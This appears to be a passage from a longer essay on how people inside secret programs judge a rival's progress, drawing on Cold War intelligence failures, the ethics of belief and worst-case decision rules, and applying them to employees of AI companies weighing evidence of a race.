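*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's predictions of when the Soviet Union would get an atomic bomb. In October 1946 the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates expected one between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. It repeated this estimate on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

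On September 3, 1949, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test. President Truman announced the test on September 23. According to Burr (2009), the CIA's analysts were so cut off from the scientific investigation that three days before the announcement they issued another paper predicting a Soviet bomb in mid-1953.

The analysts had little direct evidence, so they estimated the Soviet timetable from the American one. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, a stage the Americans had reached in December 1942, two years and seven months before their first test. Adding that interval to June 1947 gave January 1950, which the analysts called the absolute lower limit "in the worst case". The Soviets tested their first bomb four months before that date.

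The American timetable did not account for what the Soviets learned from spies, published reports and captured German scientists, or for the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. Burr thinks espionage alone saved the Soviets a year or two.

The analysts also had better evidence, which they discounted. In January 1947 a source inside a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in extracting uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal. But the analysts trusted prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviets did not have enough ore for a program on that scale. The Soviets were in fact mining new deposits in the Urals.

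Houghton blames a low opinion of Soviet science and the breakup of Groves's wartime intelligence organization. In a book published in 1949, Vannevar Bush argued that a dictatorship was badly suited to pioneering research. After the test, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson at first insisted that a Soviet reactor must have exploded.

Franck's committee had been more accurate in June 1945, when it guessed that other countries might need three or four years. A weapons scientist who quit in 1948 believing the Soviets were five years behind would have been relying on the government's best estimate, which was wrong.

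### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. By late 1957, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Air Force intelligence was predicting that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs in 1960.

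By February 1960 the forecasts were lower but still far too high. The table, from an agency history in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, compares them with the number of launchers CIA analysts later concluded the Soviet Union had.

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Air Force forecast | Forecast of the intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
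| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that missiles were being mass-produced. In fact, his engineers had built a missile too cumbersome to deploy widely and were working on better ones. American analysts saw the tests continue and assumed deployment would follow.

Money also influenced the estimates. The Air Force would get most of the new American missiles and bombers, and its estimates were usually the highest. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, expected only a few Soviet missiles by mid-1960 and about 50 by mid-1961, which was still too many but much closer to the actual number. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, recalled in an interview with The Real News Network that his colleagues took the gap for granted and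 looked down on President Eisenhower for doubting it.

CIA analysts asked American contractors what building a large missile force involved and worked out that a Soviet one would need up to 500,000 construction workers. They found no trace of such an effort. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing it. Spy planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, so nobody could prove that the missiles did not exist.

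Satellite photographs largely settled the question of the missile gap. The first fully successful mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier spy-plane flights. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, apparently told WGBH that by February or March 1961 he and his colleagues already believed that the gap favored the United States. In September, the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) formally corrected the estimate to 10 to 25 launchers that could reach the United States. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50.

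### What Ellsberg did with the number

Ellsberg learned of the new estimate that September, according to The New York Review of Books. He remembered it as exactly four missiles, all at one site. The estimate gave a range, but the CIA's later count was also four.

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) quotes from Ellsberg's memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*. When Ellsberg first worked at RAND, in the summer of 1958, secret estimates and his colleagues' analyses convinced him that the Soviets might soon be able to destroy the American bomber force in a surprise attack. He worked seventy-hour weeks and did not join the pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect. He later learned from a new estimate that the Soviets had not tried to build a first-strike force, although they had had about three years in which they could have done so. Ellsberg wrote that this "virtually demolished"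 the premise that they were bent on world conquest, as Hitler had been.

Ellsberg had lost confidence in the estimates of both the rival's progress and its aims, but he went on working for RAND and the Pentagon for years. He also contributed to the October speech in which Gilpatric told the world that America was ahead. He later judged that he and his colleagues had "unintentionally, yet inexcusably" made the world less safe. That seems too harsh a judgment of his work in 1958, when the secret reports he was reading all agreed, but it is a fairer one of what he did after September 1961.

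Someone who stayed could still have reasonably defended that choice. The corrected estimate predicted 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, and the Soviets had 91 by then. They were late, whereas Germany had never started. But this was an argument for a deterrent, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles in addition to its other missiles.

Belfield thinks the false alarm brought the ICBM buildup forward by perhaps five years. This is hard to establish, because Eisenhower had already given the American missile top priority in 1955, two years before the false alarm.

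### Ken Alibek's visit to America

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

Ken Alibek, a military doctor, became deputy head of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organization that did much of this work. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon. They thought the Americans had just hidden their program better, and Alibek saw his own work on anthrax as defending his country.

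In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation that toured former American weapons sites, including Fort Detrick in Maryland and Pine Bluff in Arkansas. He found old buildings converted to civilian research and no sign of a weapons program. By his account, military officials still wanted the delegation's report to accuse the Americans of having one. He resigned within weeks and moved to the United States by the end of 1992.

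Alibek's case is the closest in this history to Rotblat's. He had served for a stated reason, saw evidence against it, and left. But the Soviet Union was collapsing in the month of his visit, so he was also leaving an employer whose future was in doubt. Since he told the story after defecting, he also had a reason to present his earlier work as an honest mistake.

The American program had ended about twenty years earlier. Nixon's announcement was public, but Soviet officials treated it as a trick, much as American officers had treated the German physics journals. The Soviets were also breaking the treaty, which must have made it easier to believe that the other side was too. Belfield also points to institutional interests. A large Soviet military-industrial complex depended on the program and had the influence to protect it, so better intelligence might not have ended the program.

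### Why Hans Bethe refused the hydrogen bomb and then worked on it

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Edward Teller had wanted one since the war, and the Soviet test gave him a chance to press for it. In October 1949 an advisory committee under Oppenheimer unanimously opposed a crash program. Its majority argued that America's stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply even if the Soviets built a hydrogen bomb. On January 31, 1950, Truman decided to go ahead. He reportedly asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one and concluded from their answer that he had no choice.

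Washington had little evidence on whether the Soviets were trying to build a hydrogen bomb, as distinct from whether they could. They were trying, and Andrei Sakharov had joined a Soviet group working on the problem in 1948. In a confession quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, Klaus Fuchs, who had spied for the Soviets at Los Alamos, said that a Soviet agent had asked him about "the tritium bomb" in 1947. The Federation also claims that the Soviet Union built its hydrogen bomb because it heard of Teller's project, but these dates make that doubtful. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on.

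In the autumn of 1949, Teller asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, to come back. Bethe was tempted, but he talked it over with the physicists Victor Weisskopf and George Placzek. They agreed that after a war fought with hydrogen bombs, even one that America won, the world would no longer be the one they wanted to preserve. Bethe turned Teller down, and in February 1950 he and eleven other physicists publicly asked the government to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first.

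Bethe changed his mind about working on the hydrogen bomb after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. At first he hoped to prove that the bomb was impossible. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked likely to work, and Bethe reasoned that the Soviets could find it too. He spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos. He later added that somebody else would have done the work if he had not, and that he might do more for disarmament from the inside.

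The Korean War showed Bethe that communist governments would risk a war, but it was not evidence about Soviet physics. The new weapon design was better evidence, because it made a Soviet success more likely. Bethe had originally objected to what the weapon would do, whoever had it first, and neither the war nor the design removed that objection. He seems to have known this, since he told a government hearing in 1954 that he still felt he had done the wrong thing.

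In August 1953, nine months after the first American test of a hydrogen device, the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* notes that the timing shocked the United States again. That weapon used a more limited design, but in 1955 the Soviets tested one comparable to Teller and Ulam's, so Bethe had guessed correctly about them.

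Almost nobody left their jobs over the hydrogen bomb. Belfield reports that Ellsberg knew of only one person who did: his father, an engineer who designed factories and kept his reason secret.

### Why the errors went both ways

Secrecy creates the uncertainty in all these cases, but the direction of the error depends on what people already believe about the rival. The Americans, who admired German science and looked down on Soviet science, overestimated Germany's program and underestimated the Soviet Union's.

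Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival does what we do, can also lead to overestimates or underestimates. It led American scientists to expect a German bomb too early and American analysts to expect the Soviet bomb too late. CIA analysts had more success with comparisons to American projects when they used them to list the physical signs of a big missile program and then looked for those signs.

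Budget interests have a more predictable effect, because a service that wants more weapons benefits when the enemy looks dangerous. But they cannot explain the Air Force estimate of July 1949, which still gave the mid-1953 date even though the Air Force had as much reason as ever to exaggerate.

Underestimating a rival may also lead to overestimating it later, and the reverse. In October 1949, weeks after the surprise, Air Force planners judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the northwestern United States. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. In the 1970s the strategist Albert Wohlstetter studied American forecasts made after the missile gap and found that most had been too low. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, uses Wohlstetter's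 work to reject the idea that America drove the arms race. The sequence looks like overcorrection but doesn't prove it, because each estimate also had its own causes, and the September 1961 forecast for mid-1963 was right.

### Should people discount claims of a race?

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that officials and experts should be much more suspicious of such claims. They describe the Manhattan Project and the missile gap as "sprints" against opponents who were not sprinting, and argue that both brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. They add that software is harder to verify than missiles, and cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake progress in AI and lead others into a costly attempt to match it. They do not say that every alarm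 is false. Their main advice is to collect intelligence vigorously and assess it soberly.

Their examples cannot show how often such alarms are false. People remember the missile gap because the estimate was so wrong. Few people mention that the 1961 document that corrected it also confirmed the existing estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range Soviet missiles. A commenter on Belfield's earlier essay objected that it drew its lessons from two overestimates and mentioned the contrary cases only in passing. Belfield conceded that the essay could not establish a pattern. He had wanted to give readers a memorable example so that they would check whether they were really in a race.

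The possibility that a rival has been overestimated is a good reason to check an estimate. A rule of discounting threats would have been right about Germany in 1942 and Soviet missiles in 1960, but wrong about the Soviet atomic bomb in 1948 and the hydrogen bomb in 1950. It helps more to ask what an estimate is based on. The calcium shipments, satellite photographs and letters from Strasbourg were evidence of what a rival was actually doing, and were more reliable than reasoning from its general ability or character.

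Another commenter replied to Belfield that underestimating a rival can do far more harm than starting an unnecessary program. If the scientists of 1940 had wrongly dismissed the German threat, Hitler might have had the only atomic bombs in the world. The four later cases support this less clearly. The Soviet bomb had serious consequences, and Burr thinks it emboldened Stalin to approve the invasion of South Korea, but it would have had the same effects even if the CIA had predicted its date exactly. The overestimates also did harm, since they helped produce large numbers of nuclear missiles and, in the Soviet case, tons of anthrax.

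Belfield largely accepts the point about 1940. He and Ruhl call the scientists "surely right" to have pushed for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. He is more troubled that the buildup continued after accurate information arrived in 1944 and again in 1961.

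## How much can someone inside a secret program know about the rival?

Someone inside a secret program usually knows a lot about the technology and very little about the rival. Physicists at Los Alamos could judge better than almost anyone how much work an atomic bomb took, but most knew little more than a newspaper reader about the German budgets, factories and orders that determined whether Germany was doing that work. Accurate information about Germany arrived in late 1944 and reached only a few of the people building the bomb.

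### What compartmentalization kept from the scientists

Groves relied on compartmentalization, the practice of telling each worker only what the task requires. Wellerstein (2013), in *Little boxes of doom*, repeats a story from a 1946 book about a courier who drove a small box several hundred miles for the project. Nobody told him what was in it, but he was instructed to leave the car and run if anything inside behaved unusually.

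Los Alamos was less strict. According to Lamperti's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (2012), Oppenheimer and others insisted that science could not work that way, and they won considerable openness inside the laboratory. In his interview with Sherwin, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Rotblat recalled attending the coordinating council every other week, although it was mainly for section heads. There he followed problems far from his own field, such as the design of explosive lenses to squeeze the bomb's core evenly. At evening discussions, twenty or more scientists discussed whether to divide Germany after the war, but they mostly avoided talking about the bomb.

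Rotblat could not learn from any of this how far the Germans had got. The scientists had won the information they needed to do their jobs, but they could run an experiment on gamma rays without knowing whether Germany was close to a bomb. Compartmentalization therefore kept from them the fact that mattered most to anyone who had joined because of Germany, and would have done so even if nobody had wanted to mislead them.

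Goudsmit's findings from Strasbourg went to the people in charge. Houghton, who judges an intelligence effort by how well it collects information, analyzes it and convinces policymakers, rates the wartime effort a success partly because it convinced American leaders that there would be no German bomb. Lamperti writes that nobody shared the Alsos findings with the scientists at Los Alamos, although the conclusion eventually became common knowledge. Sherwin also thought that Los Alamos heard the news much later. A few scientists did help with intelligence, including the physicist Philip Morrison, who told Sherwin that until quite late he was still doing calculations to work out whether Germany was moving supplies. But each source contributed only a fragment, as Preston notes. Someone working on one fragment could easily know what the worry was without hearing whether it had been resolved.

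Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project only because Chadwick, his friend and superior, saw high-level intelligence and discussed it with him. Rotblat acknowledged that others did not have this information. Without it, a physicist who shared his moral views might have seen no reason to leave.

Goudsmit had the opposite problem. He knew more than anyone about the German bomb program but little about American plans. According to Lamperti, in early 1945 Goudsmit told a major on Groves's staff it was wonderful that the Germans had no bomb, because now the Americans would not have to use theirs. The major replied that if the Americans had such a weapon, they were going to use it.

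### When the program investigates its own rival

Secrecy tends to put the weapons program in charge of reporting on the rival. Only people who understand the weapon can interpret the evidence, and a secret program employs most of them. That is why General Marshall gave Groves the job of investigating Germany. According to another page from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves also picked the scientists for the Alsos mission, with Bush's approval.

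This gave Groves the best information available, but he also had an interest in what it showed. He needed thousands of people to keep working fast, and he would take the blame if a German bomb came as a surprise. He decided how much proof was enough and who would hear about it, though there is no sign that he invented evidence.

Such testimony deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. If Groves had announced in 1944 that Germany was far behind, a physicist should have believed him, because the news was inconvenient for him. The physicist would have learned almost nothing if Groves had said only that he could not rule out a German bomb, since he would have said that whether or not Germany was close.

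People inside the rival's program aren't necessarily easier to believe. In the summer of 1942, according to Military History Now, three German physicists who visited the Norwegian heavy-water plant secretly told the resistance that Germany was not working on a bomb. They could have been spreading disinformation. In *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*, Wellerstein (2016) thinks that even if Heisenberg had told Bohr in the strongest terms that Germany was not working on a bomb, few people would have believed it without concrete proof. The Strasbourg letters were valuable because their writers had not expected the Allies to read them.

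A second organization with different interests is a useful check on estimates of a rival. The British secret service concluded earlier than Groves, who ran the American bomb program, that Germany had no large program of its own. But an ordinary physicist in New Mexico could not consult it.

### Clifford's shipowner and the duty to inquire

In 1877 the English mathematician W. K. Clifford published "The Ethics of Belief", an essay on when people are to blame for what they believe. It opens with a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He has heard that it may not be seaworthy, and an overhaul would be expensive. He tells himself that the ship has come home safely many times and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. He comes to believe sincerely that the ship is safe, but it sinks, and he collects the insurance.

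Clifford held the shipowner guilty of the deaths because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford added that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived.

Like the shipowner's belief, the belief that Germany might be close to a bomb was convenient, though it was frightening rather than comforting. It let a physicist carry on with absorbing work among friends. Clifford also imagined someone protesting that he was too busy to study the evidence, and answered that such a person should have no time to believe either. That answer is severe when applied to people at Los Alamos who said the pace of work had stopped them from thinking about why they were there.

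Clifford allowed people to act on probabilities when they could not wait for proof. A physicist could therefore keep working because a German bomb was possible, as long as he treated it as only a possibility and kept looking for better evidence. How hard he should have looked depended on the stakes, which were enormous, and on what he would have had to risk or give up to do so.

Going around Los Alamos asking about German progress was dangerous. Security agents had built a spy dossier on Rotblat out of trips to see a friend, and a physicist asking such questions would have attracted their attention. But anyone could, with little risk, compare the size of the American effort with what a country losing a war could afford, as Rotblat did. Peierls, who had spent years reading the German physics journals and found them reassuring, had come to Los Alamos and sat on the coordinating council. A discreet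 question to him would have been worthwhile, though he might have felt unable to answer.

Clifford's essay also argues that we should rely on someone's report only if we have grounds for thinking that the person is honest, is in a position to know, and has used good judgment. Groves was certainly in a position to know. His judgment is more doubtful, because he had made it a rule to assume the worst, and a scientist inside the program could hardly test his honesty.

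### May soldiers trust their government?

Philosophers have debated a similar problem in war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer defended the traditional view that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to fight, whether or not their country's cause is just. Part of his case is that soldiers have little choice and are badly placed to judge the cause.

In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan accepts that a deceived soldier may have an excuse, sometimes a complete one, but he denies that ignorance gives the soldier a right to kill people who are defending themselves against an unjust attack. He also thinks soldiers should be more suspicious than they usually are, because governments have a long record of lying about their wars. At most one side in a war can have a just cause, and sometimes neither does, so a soldier who knows nothing else should not assume that his own side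 is right.

In one of the best replies, a 2007 article, the philosopher David Estlund argued that soldiers may have a duty to obey even in a mistaken war, provided that the mistake was honest and the decision came from a legitimate political process that was reasonably likely to get such questions right. A soldier's own judgment may be less reliable than that process.

Estlund's argument does little to justify trust inside the Manhattan Project. Very few members of Congress knew what they were paying for, and the organization that collected the intelligence on Germany was also building the bomb, so nobody independent was checking whether the original reason for building it still held.

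Scientists also have less excuse for ignorance than soldiers do. A conscript may have days to decide and face prison if he refuses, while many of the physicists had two years and were civilians who could ask to leave. (Some of the technicians at Los Alamos were soldiers and could not.) Physicists could use their expertise to estimate what the rival had to build, but such estimates can be badly wrong if they assume the rival is building it, as Urey's alarming forecast for 1943 shows. The Army could also replace an infantryman much more easily than an expert on implosion, which gave the scientists bargaining power. They had already used it to weaken compartmentalization inside the laboratory, and they could have used it to ask for regular news about Germany.

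McMahan's argument therefore applies more strongly to a senior physicist than to a private. But it applies only to what the physicist could have found out, so nobody at Los Alamos was at fault for not having read letters that were in Strasbourg.

### What should an insider conclude from silence?

Suppose a scientist thinks the rival is equally likely to be close or far behind. Six months pass, and the scientist hears nothing either way. How much the scientist can infer from this silence depends on which news the employer would share. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

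| What the employer passes on | Chance of silence if the rival is close | Chance of silence if it is far behind | Chance that the rival is close, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news, usually | 100% | 20% | 83% |
| Almost nothing | 100% | 95% | 51% |
| Bad news, often; good news, rarely | 40% | 95% | 30% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. For an employer that passes on almost nothing, the result is 0.5 × 1 divided by (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 51%. The scientist would almost never have heard good news anyway, so hearing none barely changes the estimate. People have much reason to worry about hearing no good news only if their employer usually shares it.

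If managers like to pass on alarming reports about the rival because such reports make people work harder, a scientist who stops hearing them can be mildly reassured, and has reason to ask why they stopped.

A longer silence about the rival isn't necessarily more informative. If the rival were far behind and the scientist had a separate 5% chance of hearing so each month, a year without such news would raise the scientist's estimate that the rival was close from 50% to 65%. But if the employer has a fixed policy of withholding such news, the scientist learns no more from twelve months of silence than from one.

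Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, points out that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence that it knew nothing about the American project. The Germans might have had reports that they didn't believe or didn't pass to the right people.

At Los Alamos, secrecy also hid dissent. Robert Wilson recalled that "nobody slowed up a bit" after Germany surrendered and that he knew of no one who had stopped. According to Lamperti, Wilson wrote 25 years after the first test that one might have expected at least one of the hundreds of scientists to leave. Rotblat had left under a cover story and had been required to promise not to contact his former colleagues. Wilson took the apparent lack of departures as evidence of his colleagues' consciences, but it was partly a result of the security rules.

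### What people inside AI companies can see

Employees of AI companies know much more about their own side than most Manhattan Project workers did, since they often use their company's new models before anyone outside can. They see rivals mainly through released models and benchmark scores, which makes it easy to overestimate their own company's lead. Suppose two companies are equally advanced and each keeps a new model private for four months. An employee who compares her company's private model with the rival's latest public one will think her company is four months ahead, while an outsider who compares the two companies' public models will correctly conclude that they are level.

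Employees find it hard to judge even their own company's pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports informal polls at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, in which staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. An outside assessment put the speedup in the models' progress at about two times.

That figure comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's staff worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes. They compared recent progress on well-specified tasks with progress from March 2024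 to October 2025. They judged that recent progress was likely about twice as fast, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Some people at METR could not see this material either. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discussed her colleagues' findings from the public version because she had not read the unredacted one.

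Outsiders were already missing much of the picture before this. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use that July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

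Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could still have concluded that ability jumped once and progress then returned to its old rate, but that this reading no longer fits when Anthropic's internal models are included. A researcher at a competing company would have had only the public models to judge from.

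Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the details could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious concern for anyone who fears a rival, since publishing the evidence could also help the rival. But the redactions leave outsiders dependent on METR's word. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the missing material, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused. White (2026) accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

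METR is a more independent source than Groves was. It took no payment from Anthropic and could disclose when its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, so readers at least know that something is missing. It still relies on companies for access, and it acknowledged that it might lose some by criticizing redactions. For someone worried about China, a bigger limitation is that the five companies METR lists as past partners in piloting risk assessments are all American. If evaluators with this much access to a cooperative company still had a range from 1.3 to 3, estimates of a Chinese company's unreleased work should have wide ranges too.

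### What a researcher could ask an employer to disclose

Someone who works at an AI company to help it beat a rival can reasonably ask how far ahead or behind the company thinks that rival is. A useful answer would include a range in months, the date of the estimate, and whether the company compared its unreleased models with the rival's released ones.

The researcher can ask what kinds of evidence the estimate uses, such as public benchmarks or counts of computer chips, and whether anyone who worked on it disagreed. The company can answer without naming informants, sharing classified briefings or revealing details of how it trains its models. It may have to admit that it has never looked into the question carefully, which would be useful to know for anyone who had joined because of its warnings.

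It would help to update the estimate on a fixed schedule, say every three months, even when nothing has changed. Employees would then know that silence meant no change, and managers could not pass on only the alarming news.

Employees also have reason to want an outside check. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI speeding up AI research in an Anthropic report from February, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey the company cited was too small and too coarse to show much. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic committed to closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It could let the same evaluators read its assessment of rivals and tell staff whether the summary they received was fair.

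Finally, researchers could ask for the freedom, which Rotblat lacked, to tell colleagues why they are leaving, as long as they reveal no technical secrets.

An employer may have good reasons to refuse some of these requests. But if it cites the rival to recruit people and will not share even a dated range, the researcher should give its warnings about the rival much less weight, though the refusal is not evidence that the rival is far behind.

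## Is it right to assume the worst about a rival's progress?

People who cannot find out how far a rival has progressed still have to act on some assumption. General Groves's rule, described in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told*, was to assume the worst. According to a paraphrase by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the Americans supposed that Germany's best scientists and engineers were building a bomb with the full support of German industry, until they had positive knowledge otherwise.

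Worst-case reasoning means acting as if a rival were as advanced as the evidence allows. It appealed to people in 1942 because they had almost no evidence about German progress. In letters that Houghton quotes, Arthur Compton wrote that "we dare not discount their knowledge", and Harold Urey thought it "unsafe to assume" that the Germans had been less efficient than the Americans.

Assuming the worst puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the rival is behind, and that burden can be heavy. In the summer of 1942 Vannevar Bush tried to locate German bomb plants by their demand for electricity. His staff found no new power station large enough to suggest a bomb plant, but concluded that a plant could draw on the existing grid and that the method was useless. Germany did have power to spare, so the result was weak evidence that no plant existed. But a huge new power station would have alarmed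 them, so finding none should have reassured them a little.

In April 1945, more than four months after Goudsmit read the Strasbourg letters, Groves told General Marshall that as long as Germany's uranium ore remained hidden, "we could not be sure" that the enemy was not preparing to use atomic weapons. By that standard, good evidence that Germany had no working reactor was not enough to rule out a German atomic attack.

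Groves did not apply the rule to Japan, which he thought lacked the means to build a bomb. *120 kilograms of heavy water were being delivered to the Nazis* (2025) reprints a passage of his memoir in which he added that it would have been extremely difficult to get information out of Japan. A lack of information made him more suspicious of Germany, but it was one of his reasons for not investigating Japan. He had some positive evidence about Germany, including an estimate that it was receiving 120 kg of Norwegian heavy water a month. In practice, he assumed the worst only about a rival he already had grounds to fear. This was more sensible than the rule sounds, but it required him to judge how likely each threat was.

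### A small chance of a large loss

Suppose the loss would be 1,000 if the rival wins after a program stops. Continuing the program halves the rival's chance of winning but adds a loss of 50, including the harm the program does. Comparing the options by expected value means multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results for each option.

| Chance that the rival wins if the program stops | Expected loss from stopping | Expected loss from continuing |
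|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 200 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 10 | 55 |
| 100% (assuming the worst) | 1,000 | 550 |

Continuing is worthwhile at 30% but not at 1%, and the break-even chance is 10%.

Someone who assumes the worst about the rival uses the last row regardless of the evidence. So continuing looks much better than stopping, and it looks just as good after the estimate falls from 30% to 1% as it did before.

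Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, favors stopping, even at 30%. The worst outcome of continuing is that the rival wins anyway after 50 has been spent on the program, a total loss of 1,050. The worst outcome of stopping is a loss of 1,000. People often appeal to maximin to defend assuming the worst about a rival, but those who say they are preparing for the worst are usually more optimistic about their own efforts.

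Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends a position between maximin and expected value. She argues that reasonable people may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability, as long as they still give some weight to good outcomes. In one of her illustrations, a cautious person weights the better outcome by the square of its probability. For such a person, a 1% danger counts as about 2%, and the break-even chance in the example falls from 10% to about 5%. A cautious scientist could stay in the program longer than one who uses expected value, but should still want the program to stop if the danger is only 1%.

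### When the program could cause the catastrophe

If the program also has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 by itself, its expected loss rises by 20 and the break-even chance rises to 14%. Worst-case reasoning then leads to conflicting conclusions, because we should continue if we assume the worst about the rival but stop if we assume the worst about our own program.

The philosopher Neil Manson objected to what he called the catastrophe principle, the idea that the mere possibility of a catastrophe is reason enough to take precautions. His objection was that any precaution might itself lead to a catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, compare this to a familiar reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended belief in God because unbelievers might suffer forever. The reply is that God might instead punish people who believe only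 to protect themselves.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that during the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, and the Americans went ahead with the first test, although Teller and his colleagues remained worried until it was over. The Americans thus accepted a low probability of catastrophe from their own bomb, while Groves wanted something closer to certainty about the danger from Germany.

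Worst-case reasoning gives AI developers a reason to speed up if they fear a rival's victory and a reason to slow down if they fear losing control of their own systems. Developers who fear both have to estimate how likely each danger is.

### What can be said for Groves

Underestimating a rival can do far more harm than overestimating one. In the example, an unnecessary program counts as a loss of 50 and a rival's victory as a loss of 1,000. This difference is a good reason to act on a fairly small chance, but expected value already takes it into account, which is why the break-even chance is as low as 10%.

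A better argument is that the estimate itself may be wrong. Suppose an intelligence officer puts the chance of a rival victory at 1%, but there is a 20% chance that the officer has missed a hidden site or been deceived, in which case the true chance is 50%. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 1% plus 0.2 × 50%, or 10.8%, which is just enough to justify continuing. Estimates of a secret program probably have fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely than a bell curve would suggest. The first Soviet bomb, for example, came earlier than the CIA's worst case.

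A lead can also disappear. If a program closes, its staff find other jobs and its factories run down. Meanwhile, the rival may steal a design or find a shortcut. A decision to close the program should therefore depend on the chance that the rival would overtake us before we could restart it, which is higher than the chance that the rival is ahead today.

These arguments justify distrusting a confident estimate of 1%, but not ignoring new evidence. The Strasbourg letters made it less likely both that Germany was close and that the Allies had misread the whole situation. If the chance of a complete misreading falls from 20% to 2%, the overall chance in the example falls to about 2%, well below the break-even point.

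*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes: ambiguity-aversion, a reluctance to rely on probabilities that nobody knows, and risk-avoidance, which means paying more attention to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. Ambiguity-aversion becomes a weaker reason as intelligence about a rival improves. Someone who relies on risk-avoidance still has to consider how likely the bad outcome is.

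### What the rule does to those who follow it

People who join because of an assumption that no evidence can defeat may stay forever. Groves's rule allowed for positive knowledge to the contrary, but no report can prove that a rival has no hidden plant. If a scientist demands such proof, their participation is no longer conditional, whatever reason they gave for joining. They could avoid this by deciding in advance what evidence would be enough, such as good evidence that the rival had neither a working reactor nor a uranium separation plant.

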